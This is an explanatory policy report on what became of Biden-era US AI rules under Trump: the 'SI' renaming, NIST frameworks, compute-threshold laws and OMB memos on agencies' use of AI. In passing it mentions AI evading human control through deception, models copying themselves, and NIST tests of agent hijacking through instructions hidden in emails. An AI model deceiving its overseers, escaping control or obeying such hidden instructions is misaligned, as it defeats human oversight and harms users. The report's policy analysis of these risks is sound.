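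Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a tracker that checks government pages by date, recorded how quickly the change spread. On October 2, AI.gov, the administration's main AI site, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By October 29, its title was "SI.gov" and the old abbreviation was gone. The White House had also changed a menu item from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to AI.gov remained. The fact sheet for the order used the new name retroactively, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies", but did not change the title of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan.

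Other departments were less consistent. In early December, Giella found a State Department page that called an economic security program its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed had "AI" in their names. Giella still judged officials mostly compliant. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from renaming projects that already exist.

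The president cared enough about the public name to change it on the main federal sites within a month, but left the legal definition unchanged and needed it to define the new name. The mismatch is mostly an inconvenience for companies. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes it as a terminology problem for corporate governance programs, and Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that federal usage may diverge from international standards and state laws. A firm that sells to both the federal and California governments may have to describe one product in two ways.

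### "Dual-use foundation model"

Biden's order also contained a definition with no statute behind it. It used "dual-use foundation model" for the AI systems that most worried its drafters. To qualify, a model had to meet several conditions, which the Federal Register text sets out:

- Developers had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels.
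- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training.
- It was useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

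Several of the order's tasks depended on this term. NIST had to write secure development practices and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. Companies had to report on training runs above an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the definition lost its legal force, and no statute preserved it. The revocation left in place a July 2024 NIST guide to secure software development, which still has the term in its title.

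Later texts kept parts of the definition under other names. California's 2025 law on frontier models separates the description of a model from its dangerous abilities. It defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability, and a frontier model by the computation used to train it. A separate definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of a developer or user. These risks resemble all three of Biden's examples, but they no longer determine which models are covered.

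Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a different term, "covered frontier model". The Federal Register text contains no parameter count and no list of dangers. Agencies must instead build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify. Of Biden's three concerns, this test directly addresses only cyberattacks. Classified tests can keep up with the technology more easily than a fixed parameter count, but outsiders cannot check whether the new term covers the same models as the old one.

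The turnover happened partly because the field has no settled vocabulary for its most capable systems. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably and without clear boundaries. A drafter in 2025 could pick from several terms and had no strong reason to pick the one associated with Biden.

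The general definition of AI, in section 9401(3), probably lasted both because it was in a statute and because it imposed nothing on companies. Trump chose to use it in January 2025, although a new order could have supplied its own definition for executive purposes. By contrast, "dual-use foundation model" determined which companies had to report to the government, so opponents of those duties also had a reason to object to the term.

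## Did the technical standards survive?

In the National AI Initiative Act, which also defines AI for federal purposes, Congress gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and told it to update the framework periodically. NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on January 26, 2023, and it is still the current version. More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

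The framework gives organizations a method for finding and reducing the harm their AI systems might do. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that buys a program to flag patients for early treatment might put one doctor in charge of the program's risks (govern), list the groups of patients it could serve badly (map), compare its error rates across those groups (measure) and have a nurse check its results where errors are common (manage). No law requires the hospital to do any of this, and NIST does not inspect or certify organizations that say they follow the framework.

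Strictly speaking, the framework is a guideline. In slides for a March 2026 webinar, NIST (2026) reserved the word "standard" for a document that a recognized body has approved by consensus. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a standard in this sense. It sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organization meets them. Standards bodies from many countries must vote to change ISO/IEC 42001.

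### What the revocation of Biden's order changed

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 did not affect the framework, because NIST had published it under a statute nine months before Biden signed the order. The revocation did end some federal instructions to use the framework, including Biden's instruction that the Department of Homeland Security build it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Trump also had little reason to see AI standards as a Biden project. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that Trump's first-term orders had directed NIST to lead the development of technical standards for AI.

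The Generative AI Profile had weaker protection because Biden's order had called for it. A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector. This one describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false statements presented with confidence and help with making weapons, and suggests about 200 actions to address them. NIST issued it on July 26, 2024, along with three other documents that the law firm Greenberg Traurig also traces to the order. The profile outlived the order, as Robusto had expected of finished projects, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed it in June 2026.

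One of the other three documents, AI 800-1, was a draft that advised developers on how to prevent the misuse of dual-use foundation models. NIST released a second draft days before Trump took office. Slides that NIST showed its outside advisory committee in March 2026 list three later documents from the same series, AI 800-2 to AI 800-4, but not AI 800-1 (NIST, 2026). The omission does not prove that NIST has abandoned the draft, though the Commerce Department's two unfinished reporting rules also stalled.

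### Revising the framework

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ...".

Read literally, this would change only a small part of the framework. NIST would have to remove or rewrite a category under the govern function on prioritizing diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. It could keep or cut an entry under the measure function on assessing the environmental impact of training a model, depending on how broadly it reads "climate change". The White House named only the framework. Applying the same change to the Generative AI Profile would affect more of it, because its twelve risks include environmental impacts and threats to "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

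The statute limits how much NIST can remove. Congress required the framework to define the main aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness, bias and ethics. NIST could therefore drop the category on workforce diversity, but a framework that left out biased systems entirely would arguably violate the act.

NIST has said on its website that it is revising the framework, and it listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead" in its March 2026 slides. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan, so the text that the White House wanted changed has remained official for almost half of Trump's term. Workload may explain the delay just as well as reluctance, since the plan names NIST in more than 25 actions.

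Meanwhile, NIST has kept building on the old version. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a new profile for critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) invited people in sectors such as energy, water and transportation to help shape it. The project resembles the task Biden had given Homeland Security. A month later, a national contact point added the framework to the OECD's database of AI policies, where *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding.

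NIST has also published new work on testing AI and responding when it fails. By March 2026 it had drafted practices for automated evaluations of models and published reports on the statistics of such tests and on monitoring systems after release. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May on AI incidents, including cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gives the Action Plan as the reason for the resulting report. On November 24, NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Much of the subject matter has continued under a new mandate, since Biden's officials also worked on testing and incidents.

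The September 2026 renaming affected new documents more than the framework. NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning under Biden, in January 2024, and updated it under Trump, in March 2025. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which covers attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) got its current title the day after Trump signed the naming order, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

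### Laws and contracts that rely on the framework

Texas has given the Generative AI Profile a legal role it never had under Biden's order. The state's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans several intentional uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the profile or another recognized framework. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, signed the act in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order behind the profile.

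Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI has a similar defense for a company that finds and fixes a violation and otherwise follows a recognized framework, and it names both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Such a defense has little value unless the law's duties are enforceable. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 to reconsider those duties, so the defense protected nobody in the two years after the law passed.

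Both states refer to the latest version of the NIST document. If NIST rewrites the profile, a Texas company will have to follow the new text to use it as a defense, although no Texas legislator has voted on the changes. A president can therefore change the terms of a state-law defense by directing NIST. If NIST withdrew the profile, companies could still use another recognized framework.

Governments can also give a guideline force through what they buy. In 2023, Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to draw on NIST's framework when they wrote rules for purchasing generative AI. The Defense Department has gone further in cybersecurity. Its contracts require companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST security publication. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's handbook,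 notes that no financial regulator has adopted the AI framework as a rule, but still recommends it as a way for a bank or insurer to organize its response to several regulators' expectations at once.

Companies that operate in several countries don't want to repeat the same work for each framework. NIST publishes crosswalks, tables that match parts of its framework to those of other documents, so that a company can use the records of one bias test for both. It began with a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management, and a comparison that covered the OECD's AI principles and the EU's proposed AI Act. It also planned a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001.

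Private groups make similar tables. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) matches each part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to items in a catalog of security and privacy measures and rates how closely they correspond. The group published a matching table for the Generative AI Profile on the same day in March 2026, fourteen months after the revocation. These tables show that compliance specialists still expect demand for both documents, but not how many companies follow either one or whether those companies have safer systems.

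### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has been through more changes of government. In February 2013, after a cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate, Barack Obama ordered NIST to develop voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure. NIST published the framework a year later, and in December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role in such work into law. In May 2017 Trump made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. NIST released version 2.0 under Biden in February 2024. The new version widened the intended audience to organizations of every kind and added a sixth function, govern, to the original five: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

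The framework has now outlasted three changes of party in the White House, and NIST is still organizing other work around it. In October 2026, NIST restructured its twenty-year-old security handbook for executives to match version 2.0 (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a similar alignment for guidance on technology risks across an organization. NIST has also extended the framework to AI through a draft profile, which was open for comment from December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In August 2026, it added a preliminary guide to using AI for analysis under the framework, according to *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026).

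States also made the Cybersecurity Framework part of their law. Since 2018, an Ohio company that suffers a data breach has been able to defend itself against some lawsuits by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to the framework or to one of several alternatives. The provisions in Texas and Colorado apply much the same idea to AI.

The Cybersecurity Framework is a partly encouraging precedent for the AI framework. The AI framework had a statute from the start, while the Cybersecurity Framework began as an executive order and gained a statute later. But almost everyone wants fewer successful cyberattacks, and the parties have not fought over which harms the Cybersecurity Framework should cover. They do disagree about discrimination, which the AI framework also addresses.

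### Harmonized standards in the EU

In the EU, companies can use technical standards to prove that they are obeying the law. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no figure. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the details in "harmonized standards." Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it receive a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence that they do not. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but they then have to make the technical case themselves.

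The EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonized standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. That gives them a much stronger legal position than NIST's framework, but it also makes the law depend on when the standards are finished. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began in October 2025, less than a year before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. In November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing those duties.

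European drafters could not simply adopt the existing ISO/IEC 42001 standard, because it starts from an organization's own objectives and the risks to them, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage the risk that a biased lending model poses to its reputation and still do too little for the applicants it turns away.

### Are standards politically neutral?

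Choosing between those two meanings of risk means choosing whose interests a standard should protect. The record partly supports the claim, often made by supporters of standards, that these are technical documents governments of any party can accept. But the White House considered some subjects in NIST's framework political, including misinformation, and asked for their removal. It also gave NIST new political work. The Action Plan calls for testing whether Chinese models agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and NIST's slides list a publication on the subject, about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

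NIST describes two roles for itself that can conflict. On its program page, it offers to serve as a "neutral convener" of organizations that disagree, and also aims to expand American preeminence in AI. Its March 2026 slides include the goal of positioning the United States to "dominate" in technical standards. When the best method does not suit American companies, foreign standards bodies have reason to treat NIST's proposals as those of a competitor.

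Standards also depend on who takes part in writing them. Anyone may comment on a NIST draft, but following a standard through years of committee meetings requires paid staff. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI Act's standards came from companies or consultancies, and about a tenth from civil society. This head count shows which side can afford to attend, but not who won the arguments, and companies do have technical knowledge that the committee needs.

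NIST is trying to broaden participation through "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to public comment before offering them to a standards body. It has outlined two, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. This could bring in people who would never join a committee, but it lets a US agency write the first version. In a 2026 keynote, Schlenoff reported finding no consensus standards for AI agents, so a first version could be influential there.

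Testing methods have been the least disputed part of this work. In January 2025, the month of the handover, NIST published experiments on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Its staff were still developing these tests in March 2026. Both administrations wanted to know whether an outsider could take control of an agent, but they disagreed about whether a guide to AI risk should mention misinformation.

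## What happened to the compute thresholds for reporting?

Unlike NIST's risk framework and the federal definition of AI, which place no duties on companies, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same compute threshold now appears in the laws of California, New York and South Korea.

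### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do while a model learns. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimals. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer uses the model's parameters to predict what comes next, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

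Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of 10^26. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was close to this size, and Meta reported a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 with 400 billion parameters, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

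For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should include only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

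A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text before training begins, so it can usually tell in advance whether it will cross a reporting threshold.

### The federal reporting duty

The reporting section of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Those models are usually much smaller, and officials worried that they could help people design pathogens.

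Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, shared a fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Training often runs at around 40% of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The thresholds were provisional, and the order required Commerce to set its own and update them regularly.

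Congress had never passed a law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry's capacity to supply national defense. One provision lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of the defense industry. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the Federal Register (2024) that this covered frontier models because makers of military equipment already used AI. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, how reliable the models were and how well their developers protected them from theft.

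This reasoning is less convincing for questions about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bureau justified those questions by arguing that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used such models. Republican critics thought the whole arrangement stretched a wartime law too far.

On January 26, 2024, before it had written a regulation, the bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Its proposed rule of September 2024 would have required companies to notify it each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations or any new large cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about security, the ownership of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the results of red-team tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

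The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but changed the test for computing clusters, raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring the machines to be in a single data center. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15 companies, each would need roughly two months of one employee's time a year. The thresholds were also higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would have applied mainly to models not yet released.

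Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. *AI tug-of-war*, a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, confirms that the bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. The bureau has not issued one since and does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed, but its copy dates from November 2024, so the listing is weak evidence of the proposal's current status.

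The proposal's formal status matters little, because an agency can leave a proposal pending for years. The proposal cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority, so the bureau would have to rewrite it before making it final. A future president could restart the reporting more quickly with another mandatory survey, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

### The same number in other laws

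California legislators used the 10^26-operation threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, while Biden's order was still in force. The bill covered models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It also covered new versions of those models if a developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune (further train) them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

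The wording of the state bills is good evidence that their drafters copied Biden's order. The order set its threshold at "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047, *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* all repeat that phrase exactly. Legislators working independently might have chosen the same round number, but they are unlikely to have chosen the same wording.

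Lawmakers were less sure what other criteria to add to the compute threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a 2025 draft of SB 53 that relied on compute alone. The final law applies some duties to every developer above the compute threshold and adds heavier ones for those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A startup that spends its investors' money on a training run above the threshold therefore has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes that amount.

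New York started from the older model. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The law firm Davis Polk describes the two states' compute thresholds as identical. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

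Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also focuses on large frontier developers and appears to use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
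| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models below the line | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Further criteria on how advanced and risky the model is | The government, by presidential decree |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. EU negotiators agreed on this figure in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed his order, but the number and wording differ from his, so they borrowed at most the general idea. In 2025 the Commission added a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

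South Korea's AI act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The decree refers to cumulative computation, as EU law does, so its drafters seem to have combined the European approach with the American number. When the act took effect in January 2026, officials said no existing model met all the criteria. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 a year earlier. The decree's other criteria may explain why officials did not count it.

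Compute thresholds also survived in one area of US federal policy. The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology took effect on January 2, 2025, under a separate Biden order that Trump did not revoke. It bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological, and requires them to report some deals involving models above 10^23. Commerce's export rule of January 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the weights of closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. The Treasury rule's survival suggests that the administration did not object to compute thresholds themselves. A threshold for restricting investment in China was easier to keep than one that required American developers to report.

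### A classified test in place of a number

When the Trump administration addressed frontier models again in June 2026, its Order 14409 relied on a classified cyber test instead of a compute threshold. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to identify covered frontier models. Agencies had until August 1 to develop the test and design a voluntary framework for developers.

Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), a participating developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

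Under Biden's proposal, every company above the compute threshold would have told the government about its training plans up to six months ahead. Trump's framework can give the government access to the model itself, which is more useful for testing, but only if the company volunteers and only shortly before release. It also would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at biology but poor at hacking, whereas Biden's officials planned to ask about biological weapons and about models that could copy themselves.

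A capability test measures what worries officials more directly than compute does. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the test's secrecy with the EU's published criteria. As heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out, a developer could underestimate its own model, release it and break its commitment by accident. This is why the option to ask in advance matters.

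The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could miss important models if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. But participation may be less voluntary than the order implies. According to the same analysis, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that expects such intervention has good reason to cooperate early.

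### How a fixed line goes out of date

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well.

One cause is that developers keep using more compute. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 had been among the first to reach two years earlier. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. If they are right, the 10^26 threshold, which covered almost no models in 2024, will by then cover many that are no longer close to the frontier.

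Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the EU's threshold. At the slowest rate, it would still have taken less than 2 × 10^25. These figures are extrapolations, and progress has probably been uneven across capabilities.

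Whether a legislature should raise or lower its compute threshold therefore depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone make a weapon has to fall as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 mostly takes the first approach. Its findings state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leave that problem to future legislation.

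Developers have also shifted some of their effort away from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The usual formula covers only pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it had improved GPT-5 mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025, though its published figures put its training compute below even the EU threshold.

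Most of the laws count some compute used beyond the original training run. California and New York add the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, and the EU also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data. The lapsed Commerce proposal counted fine-tuning as training too, but it applied the threshold to a "training run", so it was unclear whether a company had to add several runs together. None of these rules counts the compute a model uses after release, when it can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer.

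### Replies and proposed repairs

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but see the number as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, then judge the risk using other evidence. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it to some extent. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

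The defense of compute thresholds as a filter works well for a light duty such as reporting, where a company covered unnecessarily loses some staff time. It is weaker against the concern about dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never brings them to a regulator's attention. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate a model for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users.

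Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a company would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, and leading developers now rarely publish that figure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. This would avoid arguments about which stages of training count toward a compute threshold. California and New York have moved partway toward this approach by tying their heavier duties to revenue, but a company must still meet the compute threshold first.

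A legislature can also keep the number and let another body update it. Order 14110 gave Commerce this power, but the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust its scope. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must consider changes every year but can only recommend them. New York's responsible office can also recommend changes, in annual reports that begin in 2028. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more freedom to change the threshold and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

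Letting an official raise a threshold as technology advances helps keep it up to date, but it also lets the official raise it until it covers nobody. California's legislators chose the more rigid arrangement, so neither a new governor nor a new attorney general can change the threshold alone.

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. State law directs the department to favor definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and to align with any definition in federal law or regulation that fits the act's purposes. The department can take little from Order 14409, because the order's definition of a covered frontier model depends on a classified test that a state cannot copy.

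## What happened to the rules for agencies' own use of AI?

Biden's reporting duty for AI developers ended when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but a Trump memo keeps most of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies use AI for tasks as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and identifying veterans at high risk of suicide. The rules are stricter when a mistake could do more harm. An agency can run a bullfrog detector with little paperwork, but it must test a suicide-risk model, assess its likely effects and monitor it, or stop using it.

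Under Biden, OMB issued M-24-10 (March 2024) on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 (September 2024) on how they buy it. In April 2025, OMB replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two memos on use almost line by line. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, does the same with more attention to the differences.

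| Provision | Biden's M-24-10 | Trump's M-25-21 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Required | Kept |
| Yearly public inventory of AI uses | Required | Required | Kept |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" | Merged and renamed |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training | Required | Required, in less detail | Mostly kept |
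| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | Weakened |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Reduce unlawful discrimination | Weakened |
| Waivers for a particular system | Chief AI officer decides and reports to OMB | The same | Kept |
| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer approves | Weakened |
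| Notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Not required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" | Kept |
| Date by which safeguards must be in place | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 | Postponed |

The single "high-impact" category covers nearly the same systems as the two it replaced. In both memos, a use counts if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences, and both list uses that agencies must presume are covered. OMB removed some uses from the list in 2025, including the protection of voting infrastructure and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating and deciding who qualifies for student aid.

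M-25-21 drops the words "equity" and "bias" and requires agencies to address only discrimination that is already unlawful. Later that month, Trump signed an order rejecting disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. Most bias in AI systems is of this kind, because models usually pick up patterns from their data without anyone choosing to exclude a group. Agencies that follow the president's reading of the law therefore have to correct little of this bias.

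A person can still appeal an AI-assisted decision, but the agency no longer has to tell them that AI was involved. The Brookings commentary *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) lists five points on which the memos agree: identifying high-impact systems, assigning responsibility for them inside each agency, banning their use without safeguards, requiring particular safeguards and publishing inventories. It lists notice and equity as the two points of disagreement. In the commentary's example, someone who loses a government service because a program suspects fraud may not know enough to contest the decision without notice.

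The Biden and Trump memos both let a chief AI officer waive a safeguard on the same two grounds: that following it would increase risk overall, or that it would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Langevin nonetheless reads the Trump memo's waiver clause as more permissive. The exemption for pilots matters more, because OMB limits it to projects of "limited scale and duration" but gives no figures, so an agency could call a fairly large deployment a pilot.

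The purchasing memos also share a core requirement that contracts for high-risk AI comply with the safeguards in the matching memo on use. National Law Review (2025) notes that the Trump version adds a strong preference for American-made AI. In December 2025, OMB added another purchasing memo, M-26-04, which requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

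### Why so much of the Biden memo survived

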